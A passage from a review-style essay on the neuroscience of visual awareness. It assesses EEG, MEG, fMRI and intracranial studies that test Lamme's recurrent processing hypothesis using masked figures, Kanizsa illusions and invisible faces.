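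A response over parietal areas on both sides of the head, peaking at 121 ms, did not correlate significantly with detection, but a response further back, peaking at 160 ms, did. Activity then alternated between the back and front of the head. It appeared over parietal and frontal areas at about 200 ms, over occipital cortex with a simultaneous frontal response at 246 ms, and over parietal and occipital areas again at 350–400 ms. Most of these later responses also correlated with detection. The response at 160 ms was the most consistent difference between the two displays, and the researchers suggested that the later activity developed from it.

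This pattern fits Lamme's idea, but the correlations are fragile. With 19 people and a one-tailed test, a correlation had to reach about 0.39 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship at 121 ms. The researchers also found some significant correlations at the moment the target appeared, before the brain could have responded to it, and attributed them to attention or chance. Attention could have affected the later correlations too, because people who concentrate harder may have both larger responses and better scores.

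Boehler and colleagues (2008), in *Rapid recurrent processing gates awareness in primary visual cortex*, recorded brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that the activity produces and generally locates its source better than EEG. They used substitution masking, in which a mask can hide a target without touching it. They adjusted the task for each participant until the mask hid the target on about half the trials, then compared those trials with the same participant's other trials.

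The response they located in V1 differed between the two kinds of trial at 100–120 ms. According to the review *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions*, this was about 27 ms after the first signals in V1 and 11 ms after the first signals from extrastriate areas. The difference appeared regardless of where people directed their attention. Attention had a separate, later effect on V1, which that review places at 250–300 ms and another, *Behavior in Oblivion*, places at around 220 ms.

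Boehler and colleagues therefore provide better evidence than the 2007 experiment that attention does not explain the early difference between seen and unseen targets. They still infer feedback from timing. A signal could return from a nearby area in 11 ms, but V1 is still processing input from the eyes at that point. The first pass may have been stronger on some trials, which would have both strengthened the V1 response and improved recognition.

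### Seeing the square and getting the answer right

Participants who saw the square also knew the answer, while those who missed it were guessing. The difference in brain activity could therefore reflect the decision, or greater confidence in it, as well as the experience of seeing. This is a particular problem for interpreting the activity at 180–305 ms.

Cohen and colleagues (2024) separated awareness from the task by including conditions in which participants did not have to report what they saw. A response over the front and centre of the head at about 250–300 ms varied with awareness, with or without a report. Earlier responses varied with the strength of the stimulus, and a later one appeared only when people had to report. If the same holds for textured squares, the activity at 109–141 ms may reflect the strength of the signal more than whether anyone saw the square. The later window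 in the 2007 experiment includes the time of the awareness response that Cohen and colleagues found, but their response was much further forward on the head.

Researchers can also address the problem by making people miss the same stimulus for two different reasons. In the attentional blink, people look for two targets in a rapid stream of images. If the second comes 200 or 300 ms after the first, they often miss it because they are still occupied with the first. The second target has no strong mask, so researchers can test whether its processing fails at the same stage as it does under masking.

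Fahrenfort, van Leeuwen and colleagues made this comparison with 11 people in *Perceptual integration without conscious access* (2016). The targets were Kanizsa figures, in which discs with a piece cut out create the illusion of a shape lying on top of them. Turning the discs destroys the illusion. The researchers trained a computer program to detect from the EEG whether the illusion was present, and treated success as a sign that the brain had combined the parts into one figure.

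With a strong mask, the program could no longer detect the illusion at about 264 ms, when it was normally most successful. It could still distinguish the arrangement of light and dark areas at about 80–90 ms, so the first pass had at least partly survived. The blink made people worse at reporting the illusion but did not significantly reduce the program's success at 264 ms. A later signal, at about 406 ms, fell under both conditions, along with people's accuracy in reporting the illusion.

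Behavioural evidence is consistent with the effect of masking. In *Induction of Kanizsa Contours Requires Awareness of the Inducing Context*, Banica and Schwarzkopf (2016) found no sign that people perceived the illusory contours when a mask prevented awareness of the shapes that create them.

But the 2016 comparison was uneven, because the mask reduced performance to around chance and the blink did not. A stronger manipulation could be expected to weaken brain signals more, whatever its mechanism. When the researchers used a weaker mask in a control experiment with six people, the signal at 264 ms shrank but did not disappear.

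Noorman and colleagues corrected this in 2025. They tested 30 people and adjusted the contrast of the mask until each person detected the illusion about as well under masking as during the blink. People's confidence also turned out to distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones equally well in both conditions. Masking still weakened the illusion signal more than the blink did at 200–250 ms, but the two had similar effects at 375–475 ms. Worse performance under masking therefore cannot explain the difference at 200–250 ms.

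The larger sample also revealed two effects that the 2016 study had missed or found only in some analyses. The blink weakened the signal at 200–250 ms, though less than the mask did, and the mask slightly reduced the early response to light and dark areas at 75–95 ms. The statistical evidence for that reduction was weak, but it is a reason to describe feedforward processing under masking as largely preserved rather than untouched.

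Noorman and colleagues then tried to separate the illusion from the alignment of its edges. Their displays could also contain an ordinary triangle made of aligned line segments, with no illusory surface. They trained one program on the ordinary triangle and another on the illusory one. If the second program was better at detecting the illusion, they took its advantage as a sign of processing specific to the illusion. At 200–250 ms this advantage was present during the blink and absent under masking. Animal research links aligned edges mainly to sideways connections, and the illusory surface to both sideways connections and feedback, so the result suggests that masking disrupts feedback especially strongly. The researchers acknowledge that EEG cannot directly separate feedback from sideways processing.

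The matched performance also creates a difficulty for Lamme's hypothesis. People detected the illusion equally well in both conditions, and better than chance, although the signal specific to the illusion was measurable only during the blink. With the masked displays, people may have answered from the alignment of the edges, or the EEG may have missed a weak signal. More of this processing survived during the blink, but people did no better at the task. The processing may have remained unconscious, or people may have briefly experienced a triangle but been unable to report it.

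## The 2012 experiment on visible and invisible faces

In 2007, Lamme's group found that extrastriate cortex responded to a textured square that people could not see. Because a square is a simple shape, the result left open how much the brain can work out about an unseen image. If the brain can register that an unseen image is a face, then seeing an object must involve more than identifying what kind of object it is.

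Lamme argues in *Categorization* that conscious perception adds integration, the combining of information across neurons. A face-selective neuron only distinguishes faces from everything else, and it responds in much the same way whatever the face's colour, size or expression. Someone who consciously sees a sad friend's face takes in all of these together. Lamme borrows an analogy from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, in which each pixel in a camera registers the brightness of one spot and would do so equally well if someone cut the sensor into separate pixels. On this view, a conscious image requires the neurons to interact.

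In *Neuronal integration in visual cortex elevates face category tuning to conscious face perception* (2012), Fahrenfort, Snijders and colleagues used fMRI and EEG to look for such interaction. They compared faces that people could see with faces they could not, while keeping the input to each eye the same on average.

### Hiding a face by merging two images

Their method, dichoptic fusion, shows a different image to each eye. Each image contains a face or a house made of short tilted lines, on a background of lines tilted differently. If the images appear only briefly, the brain merges them into one. Van Den Boomen, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2015) reused the method in *Segmentation precedes face categorization under suboptimal conditions*, showing the images for 92 ms.

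The stimuli had four possible tilts. Calling them A, B, C and D, the two conditions could look like this:

| Condition | Left eye | Right eye | Merged image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible face | Face A, background B | Face C, background D | Face A+C, background B+D |
| Invisible face | Face A, background B | Face B, background A | A+B everywhere |

In the invisible condition, every spot in the merged image contains the same two tilts, so the face disappears even though each eye receives a complete picture of it. The researchers also showed uniform textures with no figure. Comparing faces with houses isolates the brain's response to the category, and comparing both with the uniform textures isolates figure-ground segregation.

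This design avoids a weakness of the 2007 experiment, in which a pattern mask followed only the invisible squares. But the two conditions match only for each eye separately. Many V1 neurons combine signals from both eyes, and the combined signal contains a figure in the visible condition and a uniform texture in the invisible one. The brain may fail to segregate an invisible face because the merged image contains no figure. Any missing activity would then reflect a difference in input as well as awareness. Fahrenfort told Medical Xpress, in *Face the facts*, that he wanted future stimuli to be better at changing what people experience while keeping the physical stimulus the same.

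### A response to faces that nobody saw

Visible and invisible faces produced similar category-selective responses in the ventral visual cortex, which runs along the underside of the brain. This cortex includes the fusiform face area (FFA), which responds more strongly to faces than to other objects.

fMRI divides the brain into thousands of small blocks called voxels. If researchers pick the voxels that respond most to invisible faces, and then use the same data to test whether those voxels respond to invisible faces, chance fluctuations will look like a real response. Fahrenfort and colleagues therefore chose voxels with one half of the data, tested them with the other half, and then swapped the halves.

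The researchers also compared patterns of activity across voxels. They could use the pattern that visible faces produced to detect invisible faces, and vice versa. This is stronger evidence than a similar average response, because two different processes could raise the average in one region by the same amount. They normalized the visible and invisible data separately, which reduced the influence of overall differences in strength. They pooled each participant's data into a single classification, scored as right or wrong. The test could therefore show that the patterns were alike across the group, but not how reliably a single invisible face produced such a pattern.

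Fahrenfort concluded that feedforward processing alone can make the brain respond selectively to faces. fMRI cannot confirm this because it measures changes in blood oxygen, which take seconds, so the measured response could include reentrant processing. EEG could have shown how early the response began, but Van Den Boomen and colleagues report that the 2012 EEG recordings contained no face-specific response, even to visible faces.

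The researchers expected the brain to register a textured face as a face before separating it from its background. But when the images stayed on the screen for 800 ms, the response to figure-ground segregation peaked first, at 209 ms, and the face-specific response peaked at about 300 ms. Photographs of faces produced a face-specific response much earlier, at 165 ms. When they showed textured images for 92 ms with dichoptic fusion, visible figures produced a segregation response, invisible figures did not, and neither produced a face-specific response.

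Van Den Boomen and colleagues suggest that a brief textured face may activate the FFA but not the wider network of face areas that EEG detects, which would reconcile their results with the fMRI findings. The claim that the first pass identifies these faces would still lack direct support from timing data.

### Three signs of integration

The differences between visible and invisible faces were much larger outside the category-selective response. Visible faces increased activity across much of the visual cortex. Fahrenfort said that this increase "went through the roof", whereas invisible faces increased activity only in the FFA and slightly reduced it in early visual areas. He acknowledged that nobody can prove a null result, but found this one convincing because the contrast was so large.

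Visible faces also strengthened functional connectivity, the statistical relationship between activity in different areas. The researchers used a method called psychophysiological interaction analysis, which tests whether two areas are more closely related under one condition than another. In simplified form:

L = b₀ + b₁H + b₂V + b₃(H × V) + error

L is activity in a lower visual area, H is activity in a higher one, and V indicates whether the face was visible. The term b₂ captures a general increase in activity for visible faces, and b₃ captures a change in how closely L follows H. A positive b₃ means the two areas varied together more when people could see the face.

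Feedback from the higher area to the lower one would be expected to produce this effect, but stronger feedforward signals or a third area that influenced both could also produce it. The equation describes a correlation and does not show which area influenced the other.

The third difference was that only visible faces changed the synchronization of neural oscillations in the EEG. These oscillations are the rhythmic rise and fall in the activity of large groups of neurons. Many researchers have proposed that neurons exchange information more effectively when their rhythms align. If so, synchronization could help bind a face's features into one percept. But it could also be a by-product of stronger activity.

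Fahrenfort and colleagues concluded that awareness was more closely tied to sustained integration than to face selectivity, because the signs of integration appeared only with visible faces. Fahrenfort still called the evidence "circumstantial". The experiment had measured markers that usually accompany integration. He wanted to use measures, such as Tononi's, that could show brain regions causing activity in each other.

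In *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography*, Haun, Oizumi and colleagues (2017) applied such measures to recordings from electrodes on the brains of six surgical patients. The patterns of integrated information corresponded to what the patients consciously perceived. The electrodes lay mainly over the temporal lobe, so the result supports a link between awareness and integration among higher areas more than a link between awareness and signals returning to V1.

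Fahrenfort also told Medical Xpress that robots would need recurrent architectures to perceive as well as people do, and that he believed these architectures would ultimately give them experience. He based this on an intuition that integration and experience are the same thing. One objection is that recurrent connections also occur in circuits that researchers do not link to consciousness, such as spinal cord circuits that help control movement, so recurrence alone does not seem enough to produce experience.

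### Whether the brain registers unseen faces at all

The 2012 argument depends on the brain recognizing a face that the person truly does not see. In *Absence of Face-specific Cortical Activity in the Complete Absence of Awareness*, Rodríguez, Thompson and colleagues questioned people more carefully and found no such recognition.

Eighteen people in an fMRI scanner saw photographs of celebrities or scrambled versions of them for 33 to 83 ms, followed by a mask. After each image they reported whether they were sure they had seen a face, were fairly sure, had possibly seen one, or had no impression of one. When they had no impression of a face, neither the FFA nor a second face-selective region, the occipital face area, responded more to the face than to a scrambled image. A decoding program distinguished seen faces from scrambled images 65–79% of the time, depending on the region, but its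 accuracy for unseen faces was 41–57%, no better than chance. An EEG experiment with 11 people also found no face-related response without awareness.

Faces that people had "possibly" seen did activate the left fusiform gyrus, along with frontal and parietal areas. If the only answers had been "yes" and "no", researchers might have counted some of this activity as unconscious, which is again the problem of the response criterion.

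But the two experiments hid faces differently. A brief image followed by a mask may produce a weaker feedforward signal, especially on trials when people miss it. In dichoptic fusion, each eye receives the same input as in the visible condition, so more information about the face could survive. *Unconscious neural processing differs with method used to render stimuli invisible* (2014) compared two ways of hiding faces and tools. When opposite colours merged and hid the objects, researchers could decode the category from the fusiform gyrus. Only one region, in the occipital lobe, carried category information under both hiding methods and in normal viewing. Decoding in the fusiform gyrus was not significantly better with the colour method than with the other method, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

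Other results are just as mixed. *Amygdala, pulvinar, and inferior parietal cortex contribute to early processing of faces without awareness* (2013) reports no difference in average FFA activity between unseen fearful faces, unseen houses and no stimulus. But in *A new no-report paradigm*, Hesse and Tsao (2020) could decode from neurons in monkeys' face areas both the image the monkey saw and the competing image it did not see. They inferred what the monkey saw from its eye movements, without training it to report. Many of the same neurons also followed the conscious percept, which makes it hard to treat face areas as a purely unconscious stage.

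Differing definitions of "unseen" may explain some of the disagreement. Stein, Kaiser and colleagues (2021), in *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli*, scanned 43 people as they viewed masked faces and houses. When people said they had not seen an image, information about its category increased from early visual cortex to higher areas, as it does for visible images. When people could not tell faces from houses even by guessing, some category information remained, but it did not increase. The brain therefore seems able to register something about a face that a person cannot tell from a house. The strong responses in face areas that some researchers have attributed to unseen faces may depend partly on people having glimpsed the faces.

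### Seeing a face or having a use for it

People can also respond differently to a face when it matters for their task. *Task relevance differentially shapes ventral visual stream sensitivity to visible and invisible faces* describes an fMRI experiment in which masked faces produced a stronger fusiform response than other objects when people were looking for faces, but a weaker one when faces were irrelevant. Whether an experiment detects a response to unseen faces could therefore depend on the instructions. Task relevance does not readily explain the null result of Rodríguez and colleagues, whose participants were looking for faces and should have shown the stronger response.

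Task relevance is a larger problem for interpreting the widespread activity that accompanies visible faces. In *Dissociating the Neural Correlates of Consciousness and Task Relevance in Face Perception Using Simultaneous EEG-fMRI*, Dellert, Müller-Bardorff and colleagues (2021) separated task relevance from awareness by showing participants the same displays in three phases. In the first, participants did a task unrelated to the faces while line drawings of faces appeared, and some did not notice them. The researchers then told everyone about the faces but kept the original task. In the last phase, the task was about the faces.

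Noticing the faces was associated most strongly with activity in the fusiform gyrus and relatively early EEG responses, and more weakly with occipital and prefrontal activity. Making the faces relevant produced much stronger and more extensive activity. Attention to a visible figure could likewise explain some of the large increase in 2012. The early EEG effects of awareness fit Lamme's emphasis on the visual cortex, but this experiment did not test whether they came from reentrant processing.

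When a textured face becomes visible, a person sees both that there is a figure and that it is a face, so the 2012 results could reflect either kind of awareness. *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness with minimized post-perceptual processing* (2026) separates the two by comparing people who noticed nothing, people who noticed only lines, and people who recognized a face. Awareness of lines came with an early response over occipital cortex, and awareness of a face added a later response over the right occipitotemporal cortex. The signs of integration in 2012 may therefore reflect seeing a figure more than seeing a face.

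### Oscillations and recordings inside the brain

Perry (2016), in *The visual gamma response to faces reflects the presence of sensory evidence*, questions whether oscillations track awareness at all. He used MEG to measure gamma activity (oscillations above about 30 cycles per second) in 25 people as they viewed faces hidden by varying amounts of noise. At the noise level where people sometimes saw the face and sometimes did not, gamma activity did not differ significantly between the two outcomes. But it increased when the image contained more of the face, even among trials on which people reported seeing no face.

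Perry had enough data to detect a large effect of awareness but could have missed a small one. He also measured the strength of gamma activity within face-responsive areas, so his result does not rule out a link between awareness and synchronization across areas. But it weakens the case for treating stronger gamma activity as a sign that someone has seen a face. In the 2012 experiment, the merged image contained a clear figure only in the visible condition, so sensory evidence and awareness changed together.

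Electrodes inside the brain avoid much of the blurring that affects EEG and MEG. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 articles based on such recordings, mostly from people with epilepsy. Early responses in the occipital and temporal lobes often occurred whether or not people saw the stimulus, while later responses, from about 200 ms, were stronger when they saw it. This broadly fits Lamme's distinction.

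The studies give conflicting evidence about what the later activity represents. In one, seeing a clear version of a picture beforehand made people more likely to recognize a degraded version, but did not change high-frequency activity in the higher visual areas. In another, high-frequency activity in the fusiform gyrus matched people's ratings of visibility more closely than it matched the strength of the image. Stockart and colleagues' own experiment with 29 patients included a condition without reports. In that condition, a program trained to recognize when people had detected a face could still distinguish stronger from weaker faces using activity in the ventral visual cortex, but not using frontal or parietal activity. The ventral activity is therefore unlikely to be only a consequence of reporting.

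The evidence on connectivity is less clear. Several of the studies found stronger connectivity when people saw a stimulus, but Stockart and colleagues point out that none included a condition in which participants did not have to report what they saw. So the increases could reflect the experience itself or what people did afterwards, such as reporting it.

The Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested synchronization in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The experiment tested these two theories, not Lamme's. Tononi's integrated information theory predicted that areas in the posterior cortex would remain synchronized for as long as a person saw an image. The consortium showed clearly visible images to 256 people and recorded their brain activity with fMRI, MEG and electrodes inside the brain, but did not find this sustained synchronization.

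The result fits poorly with the 2012 conclusion, which linked awareness to "sustained" integration, but it does not refute the idea that awareness requires reentrant processing. Signals could return briefly to lower areas without keeping them synchronized. Electrodes implanted for medical reasons tend to be sparse over the occipital lobe, so they can miss synchronization there. Because every image was clearly visible, the consortium also could not compare synchronization for seen and unseen faces, as Fahrenfort and colleagues had done.
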